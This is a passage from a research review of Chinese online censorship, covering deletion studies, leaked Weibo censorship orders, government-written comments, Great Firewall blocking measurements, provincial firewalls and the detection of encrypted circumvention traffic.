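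By default, the package did not review any posts. The owner could turn on review by keyword, forum topic or type of post, or select users for review by their IP address, earlier posts, last login or how much they had paid. The owner could also hold every post during certain periods, forbid posting at certain hours, delete posts in bulk, and send spam and political material to different censors. Other companies sold plug-ins that they promised would block keywords better.

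Sites chose their own censorship methods, which explains why earlier researchers kept finding contradictory keyword lists. The government held the sites responsible for the result, and King and colleagues suggest that it may have been encouraging competition among censorship tools. In interviews, they also found much uncertainty about the exact rules, especially at small sites with few government connections. Vague rules can be useful to a censor, because people who are unsure what is banned avoid more than they have to.

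The support staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this the researchers estimated that social media firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting government censors, the internet police or the commentators the state pays to post. That estimate implies about 1.25 billion users, close to China's whole population, so it presumably counts people once for each site they used. It also assumes that firms followed the advice and that the largest platforms needed as many censors per user as a small forum. The range is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014), a set of slides for a talk that February, put the total at about 200,000, including censors in government.

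At the recommended ratio, each censor would be responsible for 17,000 to 25,000 users. The censors could hardly have read everything, which may be another reason they focused on bursts of discussion. Human review is still a large expense. *"TikTok refugees" a mixed blessing for Chinese app Xiaohongshu*, a KrASIA article with Nikkei's reporting, cites a person close to the social media company who said censors made up over 30 percent of its 15,000 staff.

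### What the design leaves out

Although the researchers could randomly assign posts to events, they could not randomly choose which events were protests. They compared four protests with eight other events from one year, and three of the four protests involved Tibet, Xinjiang or a famous dissident. Censors might have removed posts about those three because of the subject, even if there had been no protest. The fourth, a land dispute in Panxu, is a better test, and posts about it were also much more likely to be removed. Censors also removed few of the published posts in three bursts of discussion that touched on the sensitive subjects without involving a protest: 12 percent for one about Tibet, 10 percent for Xinjiang and 6 percent for Ai Weiwei. But these bursts concerned a love story, an office with a 54-character name and artists' cats, so they are weak evidence of how censors treat serious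 argument.

"Criticism" is also a broad category. An attack on yellow-light fines is a complaint about the government's performance and doesn't challenge the Communist Party's right to rule. In a different kind of experiment, reported in *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) asked about 60 Chinese media professionals which material they would block. They tolerated criticism of performance but blocked challenges to Party rule. The 2014 researchers, however, found that censors had left up many blog posts calling for multiparty competition. The results may differ because journalists and bloggers worked under different rules. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* raises a related objection to the 2013 data, which is that much of the criticism was written in response to official requests for comment.

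The accounts were new and had no followers. Censors may allow a complaint from an unknown user that they would block from a celebrity, so the finding that stance didn't matter may hold only for obscure users. The experiment also measured whether censors caught a post, not how many people saw it.

The method is also poorly suited to studying state censorship in most other countries. Jennifer Pan, one of the three researchers, notes in the China Leadership Monitor that most other governments have to ask foreign platforms to remove posts. The same experiment in those countries would therefore mostly measure the platforms' own rules.

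### Tests since 2020

No published study appears to have repeated the randomised comparison on current Chinese systems. Most later work has looked for the words that trigger a filter. *Censored Contagion II* (2020), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes daily tests of the messaging app WeChat during the first months of Covid-19. The researchers created a group chat with three accounts of their own, one registered to a mainland Chinese phone number and two to Canadian numbers. They used one Canadian account to send the text of news articles and checked whether the Chinese account received it. When an article did not arrive, they cut it down until they had the shortest text that still triggered the block.

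Between January and May 2020, researchers found 2,174 blocked keywords and keyword combinations on WeChat. A combination blocks a message only if every part appears in the text, so "Xi Jinping" and "epidemic spread" together would block a message even if neither would alone. Combinations are more precise than the lists of 2013, but they still block neutral and official material. According to the South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*, 51 of the blocked combinations referred to official policies that news media accessible in China had reported.

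Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, tested the email service without delivering anything by addressing messages to a mailbox that did not exist. If the text was acceptable, the server replied that the mailbox was unavailable, and if it was forbidden, the server rejected the content. They found 173 blocked keyword combinations, as well as some phrases that switched a block off when they appeared in the same message. One of these phrases was the name of the banned religious movement Falun Gong, written in traditional characters, and the researchers could not explain why. They also looked for signs that software was judging messages as a whole, but found only keyword rules.

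Both studies show that major services still used crude matching in the 2020s, at least for private messages, which companies must check too quickly for a person to read them. But the studies counted rules, and did not measure what share of protest posts gets through, compare praise with criticism, or test public posts, which human reviewers also check.

Tests of public posts have been small. Citizen Lab's *TikTok vs Douyin* (2021) reached no firm conclusion about political censorship of posts on TikTok and did not test posts on Douyin, its Chinese sister app. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Xiaohongshu blocked an entrepreneur in Los Angeles in January 2025 after she posted pictures containing the Tibetan and Taiwanese flags to see what would happen. Without similar posts on harmless subjects from similar accounts for comparison, it is unclear how much the flags contributed to the block.

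A full repeat of the 2013 experiment would be useful. If a language model now decides which posts to hold, its decisions should account for much of the extra censorship of protest posts, compared with almost none for the software used then. It should also hold far fewer posts about traffic fines than that software did.

Such an experiment would also be harder to run now, because real-name registration requires an identifiable person behind each account. Removals are less visible, too. Batke and Edelson describe in *Service-Level Censorship* how Weibo began showing some banned posts to their authors as if it had published them, and how WeChat stopped telling users that it had blocked a message. Researchers would need other accounts to check what readers could see.

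The state can run such tests more easily. Chinese government purchasing records show that in 2020 the internet regulator hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a system that would automatically post illicit material on commercial platforms and test their responses in real time. A tester who writes the forbidden posts knows how many there are and can therefore calculate a platform's recall, which outsiders have been unable to obtain.

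## Deletion records and leaked logs

Outsiders can track which posts a platform removes, but they can't count the forbidden posts it misses. Researchers have kept records of deleted Chinese posts since about 2011, and leaks have since revealed one platform's instructions to its censors and the emails of a local propaganda office. Most of these records come from 2011 to 2014, so researchers can sometimes compare censors' instructions with what was deleted.

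### Bursts of discussion

The 2013 study by King and colleagues mostly covered blogs and forums, and left out microblogs such as Weibo. The researchers chose 85 topics, ranging from the artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, and collected posts about them from 1,382 sites in the first half of 2011. Their software could usually copy a post before human censors removed it. Deletions were easy to confirm because sites left notices where the posts had been. The main collection held 3.7 million posts, and the team analysed a random sample of 127,283. Further collections brought the total to 11.4 million.

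Censors removed about 13 percent of posts overall. The researchers had grouped topics by how sensitive they expected each to be, but these ratings were a weak predictor of removal. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the topics rated most sensitive, 17 percent on the middle group and 16 percent on the least sensitive.

Events were a much better guide. Discussion of a topic usually stays at a steady level, then jumps when something happens. The team looked for days when the number of posts was far above normal, found 87 such bursts, and read the posts to identify the event behind each one. Two people then independently sorted the events into five types and disagreed about only one, in which students threw shoes and eggs at the designer of the Great Firewall. That event was both a group action and a criticism of the censors.

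For each burst, the researchers subtracted the topic's usual deletion rate, typically 3 to 5 percent, from the rate during the burst. The rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 points for other news. Censors removed a large share of posts about the remaining two types, pornography and criticism of the censors, throughout the six months.

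Whether a post supported or criticized the government made no measurable difference to its chance of being deleted. The researchers examined Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in the city of Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. Censors deleted about 80 percent of both critical and supportive posts on these events, including one that condemned the bomber and praised the government's compensation rules. For posts about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, they deleted about 10 percent of each kind. A post calling the government of Yulin city shameless and greedy stayed up.

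One of the most heavily censored subjects was a non-political rumour. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to the shops because of a false claim that iodine in salt protected against radiation. The collective-action theory gives a reason to delete this rumour, since people were acting together without the government's direction, but the state-critique theory gives none. However, many governments would want to stop a false health rumour that was emptying shops, so the case is weaker evidence about protest than it first appears.

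### Criticism the government had asked for

Chinese ministries and provinces often publish draft policies and invite comments, a practice that *Is Consultation the New Normal?* (2017) traces across more than a hundred of them. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky point out that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with these consultations.

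Counting requested and unprompted criticism together can hide censorship of criticism. Suppose people write 100 critical posts about a policy, 60 in reply to an official request and 40 unprompted, and censors delete 3 of the 60 and 12 of the 40. If censors also delete 15 of 100 supportive posts, the deletion rate is 15 percent for both criticism and praise, and they seem indifferent to which side a post takes. But they deleted 30 percent of the unprompted criticism, twice the rate for praise.

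Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the 2013 study's aggregate data, examined censorship directives, and called for "a more conservative version" of its thesis. Their objection mainly affects the claim that criticism is safe when no protest is involved. It does little to explain why censors deleted 80 percent of posts about the bombings and the Mongolian protests.

Counting all criticism together also hides a difference in what gets censored. Shao found that media professionals were far more likely to censor a complaint about public services if it also questioned the Party's leading role.

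### Minutes, hours and weeks

The 2013 study found that most deletions happened within a day. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) measured the delay in minutes, because a protest can begin and end within a day. The researchers started with 25 Weibo users who wrote about sensitive subjects, then added people whom those users often reposted and who had also had posts deleted. From 20 July to 8 September 2012, their software checked about 3,500 accounts once a minute.

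Weibo's error messages helped distinguish censorship from authors' own deletions. "Permission denied" appeared only when the platform had removed a post, while "post does not exist" could mean that either the platform or the author had removed it. Of 2.38 million posts, 4.5 percent returned "permission denied" and 8.3 percent returned "post does not exist."

Among the posts that Weibo had certainly removed, the most common age at deletion was between five and ten minutes. Weibo deleted nearly 30 percent within half an hour and about 90 percent within a day, though a few lasted more than a month. Deleting Lin's comment after forty minutes would have been quicker than most deletions. The percentages exclude forbidden posts that Weibo never found.

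Deletion records also cover unusual users. On 20 July 2012, Zhu's team recorded 1,056 confirmed removals among its 3,500 accounts, while a Hong Kong project that followed about 300,000 popular accounts recorded 54. Estimates of the share of all Weibo posts that censors removed range from 0.01 percent to 12 percent, probably in large part because researchers chose to follow different users.

Weibo could work this fast partly because one decision often removed many posts. More than 82 percent of the deleted reposts disappeared within a few minutes of other reposts of the same original. Zhu and colleagues calculated that to read every post, Weibo would have needed 1,400 people working at any moment, or 4,200 over three shifts, if each person read 50 posts a minute.

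The team also measured how long each subject circulated before heavy deletion began. Posts about a sex scandal lasted 47 minutes, and posts about deadly floods in Beijing lasted about one to three hours. Complaints about abuses of the one-child policy lasted 33 hours, and claims about corpse-processing factories in Dalian lasted 22 days. Subjects that the wider public was also discussing tended to disappear sooner, perhaps because censors paid them more attention or because more readers reported them.

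At 3:25 a.m. on 27 July 2012, Weibo began deleting 44 posts that contained the phrase "37 people", a reported death toll from the floods. It removed them all within five minutes. The posts were two to five days old, came from different users and had no picture or original post in common, so someone had apparently just banned the number. If so, a language model that interpreted the posts correctly on the day they appeared would not have given Weibo a reason to delete them, because the number was not yet banned.

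The other case was a pun. Users wrote "Celestial Empire", an ironic name for China, with a first character that looks almost right but also resembles the word for "bastard". Weibo left some of these posts up for weeks, then removed 14 within minutes on 22 August. The problem in the floods case was timing, but here Weibo failed to recognise the insult, and a model that recognised it could have caught the posts on the first day.

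None of these figures measures how many people read a post. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people see a post immediately and the number who have seen it doubles every ten minutes. It will reach 80 people after half an hour, 640 after an hour and about 41,000 after two. Most posts never spread like this, so how quickly censors delete them matters little. But deletion doesn't make people forget what they have read, so for the few posts that do spread this way, an extra half hour can determine whether the news reaches a neighbourhood or a city.

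### Orders and traffic

In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* found that someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party. They protested on Weibo, and a couple of hundred people gathered outside the paper's offices even though Weibo was censoring the subject. *The business of censorship* (2016), from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), quotes the instructions Weibo's censors received that week. A former employee had kept most of the censorship department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Weibo's parent company, Sina, would not confirm that they were genuine.

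On 3 January, managers told staff to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief and calls for his resignation, but to leave "ordinary negative posts" alone. The next day they warned staff not to be stricter than Tencent, which ran a competing microblog. On 7 January they told staff to stop most posts from being shared and to hide calls for protest from everyone except their authors, but added, "Do not overkill." Two days later, when a Beijing publisher threatened to resign over the affair, staff were told that the news "must be completely killed."

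Weibo's managers were cautious because heavy censorship drives users away, and Tencent was ready to take them. But too little censorship could get a site closed. China's first microblogging site, Fanfou, had to close for 16 months after its users posted about the 2009 riots in the city of Urumqi. Weibo's managers therefore tended to choose the mildest measure that would work. They did not order staff to hide a post if blocking shares was enough, or to close an account if suspending it was enough. They dropped this restraint for the most sensitive news. After an armed attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, the log included the warning, "The police are watching. Everyone, be careful."

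In *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, Miller (2018) coded the same leaked documents and found that Weibo disobeyed 16 percent of government directives, mainly because it feared censoring more strictly than Tencent. He also blames the number of agencies giving orders. According to the former employee, even the Ministry of Agriculture could have posts removed. One Sina employee collected these orders over messaging apps, attended government meetings to learn what officials wanted in general, and passed on both precise and very vague commands.

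Companies also had to turn each new directive into keywords themselves, according to an account of a Weibo censor's life in China Books Review (2026), and the results could be absurd. In 2011, after online calls for a "Jasmine Revolution", censors removed videos of President Hu Jintao singing a traditional song about jasmine.

Better software would help with only some of this. A company that wants to delete as little as it safely can should welcome a language model that makes fewer mistakes, since each false positive needlessly annoys a user. But in the cases Miller counts as disobedience, Weibo had the order and chose not to follow it. A model would not change that choice unless it made obedience less burdensome or disobedience easier for officials to detect.

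### Who gets reported

Weibo also sent information about some users to the authorities. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used the leaked orders from 2012 to study when this happened. They recorded whether each order dealt with collective action, criticism of the government or local corruption, and whether it distinguished users by influence or posts by tone and number of reposts. They then used a statistical model to test which of these features were associated with an instruction to report someone.

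None of the three subjects significantly predicted whether an order told staff to report someone. The strongest predictor was a reference to the user's influence, such as having many followers, followed by a reference to "extreme" content. Orders that mentioned reposts or incitement were also more likely to tell staff to report someone. For example, in March 2012 a rumour spread that Yang Lan, a famous television host, had become a US citizen. Censors were told to delete the posts of "small users" and report the "big users". Nobody was planning a protest over the rumour, but it suggested that successful insiders were losing faith in the country.

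Government manuals that Gallagher and Miller collected give a reason for this focus. One describes more than 30 incidents that went viral on Weibo in 2011 and 2012. Only 7,584 posts about these incidents were reposted more than 500 times, and 305 people wrote two-thirds of those posts. An official who can persuade or frighten those 305 people has far less need to read everything else. The manuals recommend controlling such people but also courting them with regular meetings and invitations to visit major public projects.

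The title *Who not what* somewhat overstates the result, because whether a post stirred people up mattered as well as its author's influence. Gallagher and Miller treat "inciting" and "extreme" as descriptions of how a post is framed, separate from its subject, but a censor still has to read the post to apply either label. Checking an author's follower count doesn't require a language model, but recognising incitement is the kind of judgement that such models make easier.

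An author's follower count may matter less for deletion. Zhu and colleagues found that, among posts Weibo removed in 2012, it had no significant effect on how long a post lasted. Posts by people who had often been censored disappeared faster, but those people may have been writing about more sensitive topics.

### What stayed online

A surprising number of posts about protests remained on Weibo despite censorship. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, an earlier version of their 2017 study of Weibo, Qin, Strömberg and Wu count more than 2.5 million posts about protests, 382,000 about riots and other violent conflicts, and 5.3 million about corruption. "Tear-gas bomb" was among the words that stood out most in the posts about conflicts.

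These numbers are compatible with heavy deletion. If censors had removed 80 percent of posts about protests, people would have written 12.5 million posts, of which 2.5 million remained. Some of the 2.5 million may also have disappeared later. The company that gathered the data downloaded posts from the most popular accounts at least once a day and from the least popular once a week, so it could copy a post hours before Weibo deleted it. This problem is worst for popular accounts, because Weibo would already have made most of its deletions by the time of a weekly download.

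A surviving post doesn't mean that its author was safe, either. Liu Hu, a reporter in Guangdong, accused several officials of corruption on Weibo, the kind of information that selective censorship is supposed to preserve for Beijing. Police arrested him in August 2013 for "fabricating and spreading rumors", and he spent a year in prison before they dropped the charges.

These studies disagree largely because they measured different things. King and colleagues recorded what censors took down, Gallagher and Miller examined whose names went to officials, and Qin and colleagues counted what someone could still find hours or days later. All three findings can be true of one event. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, Weibo's censors were instructed to let the news circulate, hide posts that appealed to other cities, and report the original poster.

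But the evidence conflicts on whether censors judged posts one at a time. According to the 2013 study, they delete everything about a dangerous event. One of the most heavily censored events in the study was a June 2011 riot in Zengcheng, part of Guangzhou, after a confrontation between security guards and a pregnant street vendor. The leaked Weibo orders about what is almost certainly the same riot told staff to leave up official reports, calls for peace and stories of police bravery, but to remove claims that the woman had died or that the government had fired first.

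Blogs and forums may have had cruder rules than Weibo. Weibo's reviewers may also have been unable to follow such detailed orders. According to CPJ, Weibo had about 150 censors, and its system processed about 3 million posts a day out of roughly 100 million. If the censors had checked all 3 million themselves, each would have had 20,000 to judge a day. At Zhu's rate of 50 a minute, that is nearly seven hours of work every day, with no days off. A tired reviewer might well delete anything that mentioned the riot. In that case, the censors seemed indifferent to praise and blame partly because they didn't have enough time to read the posts carefully.

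### Comments written by the government

People who secretly post for the Chinese government are known among internet users in China as the "50-cent party", after a rumour that they are paid 50 cents per comment. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Many of the emails were from people who sent in copies of their comments to prove they had done their work. King, Pan and Roberts (2016) extracted 43,797 of these comments for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*.

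More than 99 percent of the comments came from government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and a district court. The researchers found no sign of payment per comment or automated posting. In a random sample of 200 comments, none attacked foreign countries or debated with the government's critics. The researchers estimate that about 80 percent of the full set was what they call cheerleading: patriotic slogans, thanks, and praise for revolutionary martyrs.

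Their estimate that the government writes about 448 million comments a year scales this one district up to the whole country:

1. The emails contained 30,215 comments from one 12-month period. They also revealed 202 Weibo accounts that existed almost entirely to post for the government, and the researchers identified 829 more in the district. Scaling up by the number of accounts gave about 154,000 comments a year.
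2. That was 0.53 comments for each internet user in Zhanggong. Applying the rate to Jiangxi province gave 10.65 million.
3. Dividing that by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gave 0.73 comments each. Multiplying by China's 618 million users gave 448 million.

The second step implies that Jiangxi has about 20 million internet users, but the third uses 14.68 million. Applying the rate of 0.53 to the whole country gives a total of about 328 million. A larger uncertainty is whether the one district whose emails happened to leak is typical of China. "Hundreds of millions" is a safer description than 448 million.

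To find the extra accounts, the researchers looked for users who had commented on or forwarded the local government's Weibo posts and had ten or fewer followers. They checked a similar method elsewhere in China by sending users private messages that asked, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of guiding public opinion online. Among those who replied, 59 percent of suspected government commenters said yes, compared with 57 percent of known commenters from the leak and 19 percent of ordinary users. Only 6.5 percent replied, but the close match between suspected and known commenters supports the method.

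Slightly more than half of the comments went on government websites. The other 212 million or so went on commercial sites, where they made up roughly one in every 380 of about 80 billion posts a year. The paper's figure is one in 178, which counts all 448 million comments. So few comments would hardly be visible if they were spread evenly, but officials posted them in bursts. On the evening of a deadly 2013 riot in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

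The researchers conclude that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to protest. The timing after Shanshan fits this, as does an instruction to "actively guide public opinion" during emergencies. But the largest burst, of more than 18,000 comments, came around Qingming, the annual festival for honouring the dead, and others came around political meetings. The government worries about protests at such times, but officials anywhere might also post patriotic messages on a patriotic occasion. The emails show what officials posted and when, but not whether the posts stopped anyone from discussing a riot.

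This kind of flooding depended on people copying out slogans at work. With a language model, far fewer staff could produce the same comments. The model could also write the arguments that these officials avoided, but they seem to have avoided arguing by choice, since replying to a critic draws attention to the criticism.

### Has tolerance narrowed?

These records cover a period that ended more than a decade ago, when censorship seemed in one respect to be getting softer. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives and found that propaganda officials were banning fewer news reports over time and telling the media how to cover more of them.

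Later evidence suggests that the range of forbidden subjects has widened. In April 2018 the government closed Neihan Duanzi, an app for jokes and short videos that rarely carried political criticism. Its users had begun to meet in person and recognise one another by honking car horns in code. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises a paper by Zirui Yang, who argues that citizens of authoritarian countries seldom object to censorship because it comes to seem normal once it extends beyond obvious political threats.

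In *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, Zhang, Xu and Liu (2024) give pressure on local officials as another explanation for what they call the shrinking space for online expression. In the summer of 2022 they spent three months in the internet office of an urban district in eastern China and interviewed 42 current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees to watch more than 60 platforms, and its superiors expected hourly reports. Staff most feared that a superior would find a critical post before they did. The office hired a private monitoring company, borrowed workers from other departments and organised people to report posts in large numbers.

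Complaints about late-night noise or neighbourhood pollution make up much of what such offices handle. Higher officials may want to see these complaints, but local leaders want to look good. An office with seven employees has too few readers, so a language model would help it a great deal. It might also help local officials remove the complaints that Beijing uses to monitor them.

Neither paper measures how often platforms now delete criticism. In the 2013 study, platforms deleted about 10 percent of posts on policies and prices when no protest was involved. A similar count today would show whether tolerance has fallen. Counting criticism that officials had invited separately would avoid the earlier mistake of mixing it with the rest.

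### Posts that leave no record

Deletion records also miss the posts that software stopped before publication. Zhu's team tested Weibo's filters by hand and found that the platform did not always tell users it was blocking their posts. When they included the syllables "falun", from Falun Gong, Weibo showed a message about a delay in "server data synchronization" and held the post for more than five hours. When they used the initials of the activist Chen Guangcheng, the post looked normal to its author but was hidden from everyone else.

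Measures milder than deletion are also easy to miss. In the *Southern Weekly* affair, Weibo's main instruction was to stop people from sharing posts. A researcher checking for deletions would have counted those posts as uncensored. The leaked orders reveal such measures, but they come from one company and record what managers wanted, which tired reviewers may not have carried out.

The man who leaked the Weibo orders said that police used information from his department to harass people around anniversaries of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. If those people then stopped posting, the data would have looked the same as if they had nothing to say.

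## Measurements of network blocking and circumvention

Researchers have tested more than a billion domain names against the Great Firewall by sending requests for them and recording which ones fail. This has let them count the harmless sites on its blocklists as well as the forbidden ones, and observe the censors correcting some of their mistakes.

### What a border filter can see

When someone in China opens a foreign website, the browser first looks up the site's numerical address. The Great Firewall reads the lookup and, if the site's name is on its list, sends back a false address. It can't stop the true answer, but the false one usually arrives first because the firewall is closer to the user, so the user's computer accepts it. Some countries send people to a page saying that the site is blocked. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) found that China's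 firewall instead gives out working addresses that belong to unrelated companies, including Facebook and Dropbox. The user sees only that the site won't load, which could be an ordinary fault.

If the lookup gets through, other filters inspect the connection itself. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) explains that the firewall can read everything on an unencrypted connection (HTTP), including the text of the page, but on an encrypted one (HTTPS) it has to rely on the site's name in the opening message. When it finds a forbidden name, it sends both computers forged instructions to end the connection. A newer protocol, QUIC, encrypts the opening message too, but with a key that anyone watching the connection can work out. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues) reports that the firewall has been decrypting these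 messages on a large scale since April 2024.

Encryption hides what a site sends to a particular reader, so a language model inspecting traffic at the border would have almost no text to analyze. But censors can visit a public website like anyone else, and a model could help them decide which sites to block. The domain ccpcoronavirus.com appeared on Hoang and colleagues' test list in April 2020, and the firewall did not block it until July. Another Covid site stayed unblocked from April to September. Hoang and colleagues infer from such uneven delays that both people and software maintain the blocklist. If the delays came from a shortage of people to review sites, a language model that checked new websites every day could shorten them greatly. It would make less difference if the sites were empty at first or officials had not yet decided to ban them.

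### Counting blocked sites

The Great Firewall inspects traffic entering China as well as traffic leaving it, so researchers can trigger it from abroad. GFWatch, the system behind the 2021 study, sends domain name lookups from a university network in the United States to two machines in China that the researchers control. These machines never answer lookups, so any answer must come from the firewall. The researchers then repeat the tests that drew an answer, this time from inside China. They test each domain name at least three times a day because the firewall sometimes misses requests when it is busy.

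Between April and December 2020, GFWatch tested 534 million names and found 311,000 that the firewall censored. About 41,000 of these belonged to unrelated sites whose names happened to match a blocking rule. The rule for torproject.org, the website of the anonymity network Tor, matched any name ending in those letters, so it also blocked mentorproject.org. Three short rules, for 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com, together blocked about 15,000 unrelated names.

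On these figures, the list's precision was about 87 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers counted a block as intended whenever the blocked name belonged to the domain in the rule, regardless of what the site contained. For example, a recipe blog on a blocked blogging service would count as an intended block. The firewall also blocked scratch.mit.edu, the website of Scratch, a programming language for children.

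The damage also reached other countries. The researchers found false addresses for 77,000 censored domains in public lookup services used worldwide, such as Google's and Cloudflare's.

The firewall overblocks because its rules are simple. It has to handle a huge volume of traffic without delaying it much, so it compares domain names with short patterns and doesn't examine the sites themselves. Loose patterns also save the censors from listing every variation of a name. But a more precise rule can require little extra computation. When the team tested the firewall again with a new system, GFWeb, the censors had corrected nine of the ten worst rules from 2020 by adding a dot before the name, so that each rule matched only the intended site and its subdomains. This eliminated most of a large class of false positives without any software that understands language.

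GFWeb tested 1.02 billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023. It found 943,000 domains blocked by the filter for unencrypted connections and 55,000 blocked by the filter for encrypted ones, possibly because the unencrypted filter is older and takes fewer resources to run. These totals are not comparable with the 2020 count of 311,000, which included many subdomains of the same sites.

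Researchers can find only the blocked domains they test, so they can't measure the full size of the blocklist. Over the same 20 months, OONI, a project that relies on volunteers, tested 13,000 domains on unencrypted connections and found 275 censored. Testing from abroad also misses some blocks. About 1,000 domains, many belonging to Google or to circumvention tools, triggered the filter for encrypted connections only when the request came from inside China.

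The number of blocked domains is also a poor measure of how many people blocking affects. More than 98 percent of the blocked domains in the GFWeb study were outside the 100,000 most popular sites, and many no longer existed or had no content. Blocking Google affects far more people than blocking 10,000 abandoned gambling sites, but it adds only a few domains to the count.

### Provincial firewalls and exported systems

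In August 2023 people in Henan, a province of nearly 100 million, began reporting that they couldn't open websites that worked elsewhere in China. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, rented servers there and found a second firewall, which inspected traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other parts of China. They tested 227 million domains a week between December 2023 and March 2025, with a seven-month gap. The Henan firewall blocked 4.2 million of them at some point, compared with about 742,000 for the national one.

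Much of the difference came from a few very broad rules. One of them, \*.com.au, covered most Australian business websites. On three days in early 2024 it blocked all 5,334 such sites in the researchers' list of a million popular domains. Henan also blocked the websites of Texas, Alabama and the city of Seattle, which the national firewall did not block.

The total of 4.2 million overstates what was blocked on a typical day, because Henan kept adding and removing these rules. Half of the popular domains Henan blocked were blocked for 21 days or fewer, while more than half of those on the national list stayed blocked for all 256 days of testing. In a one-day test of 10,000 popular sites in July 2024, the national firewall blocked about 479 and Henan's blocked about 122.

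Wu and colleagues suggest that Henan's censors focused on business and economic sites because of the 2022 protests over frozen bank deposits. That is possible, but a rule that blocks every address ending in .com.au will block many business sites whatever its purpose.

The researchers found no provincial firewall in six other places, including Jiangsu. But they tested those places only from one cloud company's data centres, so they could have missed filters on home or mobile connections. Leaked files give some reason to keep looking for provincial firewalls. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of code, work logs and messages leaked from Geedge Networks and a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, helped design the Great Firewall. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that the files show Geedge has provided services to governments in Xinjiang,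 Fujian and Jiangsu.

Geedge also sells abroad. Its main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom operators can install to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, lists pilots or deployments in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan. Companion software lets security agencies search for VPN users and write new blocking rules from what they find. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* adds that the systems can slow chosen traffic, insert malware and track individuals in real time. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, Geedge built a tool to find the servers used by Psiphon, a free circumvention app, so they could be blocked nationwide, according to the press report *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship*.

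Elsewhere, blocking is often less uniform. Wu and colleagues note that thousands of private internet providers in Russia each run their own filters, so which sites a person can open depends partly on their provider. The Russian regulator has also placed centrally controlled filtering equipment in providers' networks under a 2019 law. Indian providers also differ, and in one study cited by Zhang and Sastry, Jio was the only provider that checked the site names in encrypted connections.

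Russia has also begun using an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved services. In September 2025 its digital ministry published a list of domestic services that would stay available during mobile internet shutdowns, including the state services portal and the social network VKontakte. An allowlist automatically blocks sites that the censor hasn't noticed, which a blocklist would miss, but it overblocks far more than even Henan's rules. A government willing to accept that much overblocking has little need for software that reads content, because it no longer has to find the forbidden material.

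### Recognising circumvention traffic

To block a VPN or similar tool, the censor has to find its relays. Batke and Edelson recount in *Evading the Locknet* that in 2009 China's censors read Tor's public list of relays and blocked every address on it. By 2016 they were downloading the code of each new Tor release and blocking the relay addresses in it before anyone in China could use them. By then the firewall could also detect suspicious connections and test the servers at the other end.

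Developers responded by making their tools harder to recognise. Some tools encrypted every byte from the start of the connection, leaving no header to identify them. But ordinary traffic nearly always begins with something recognisable, even when the rest is encrypted, so a connection that looks completely random stands out.

In November 2021 China's Great Firewall began blocking fully encrypted connections immediately, without testing the server first. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out how it did this by sending random data from China to their own servers abroad and varying the data until the blocking stopped. They found that the firewall checked the first packet of data for signs of ordinary traffic, such as readable text or the opening of a common protocol, and treated anything without them as suspect.

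To estimate how often the rules would block ordinary traffic, the researchers applied them to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, without blocking any. The rules flagged about 0.6 percent, and probably few of those were circumvention. An error rate that low can still be too high for a national filter. If one connection in 1,000 is circumvention and the rules catch all of them, a million connections produce 1,000 correct blocks and about 6,000 wrong ones, so only about 14 percent of blocks are correct.

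The censors avoided most of this damage by choosing where to apply the rules. They watched only certain address ranges, mainly in data centres where people commonly rent servers for relays, and left 98 percent of the addresses the researchers tested alone. If one connection in 20 to those data centres is circumvention, the same rules produce 50,000 correct blocks and 5,700 wrong ones per million, and precision rises to 90 percent. (The shares of circumvention traffic here are invented, since nobody outside the system knows the real ones.)

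Even in those ranges, the firewall blocked only about a quarter of suspect connections, apparently at random. Blocking only a fraction reduces correct and wrong blocks by the same proportion, so it doesn't improve precision, but it saves computing power and still makes a relay very unpleasant to use. After each block, the firewall also blocked the user's connections to the same server port for three minutes. The chance of making ten connections without triggering a block was about 5 percent.

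Developers began changing their tools in January 2022, and the changes were still working in February 2023. The firewall stopped this kind of blocking in March 2023, according to *USENIX Security 2023 AE*, a notice from GFW Report, a group that studies the firewall. The censors have never explained why, but they may have decided that the blocking no longer caught enough traffic to justify the damage it caused.

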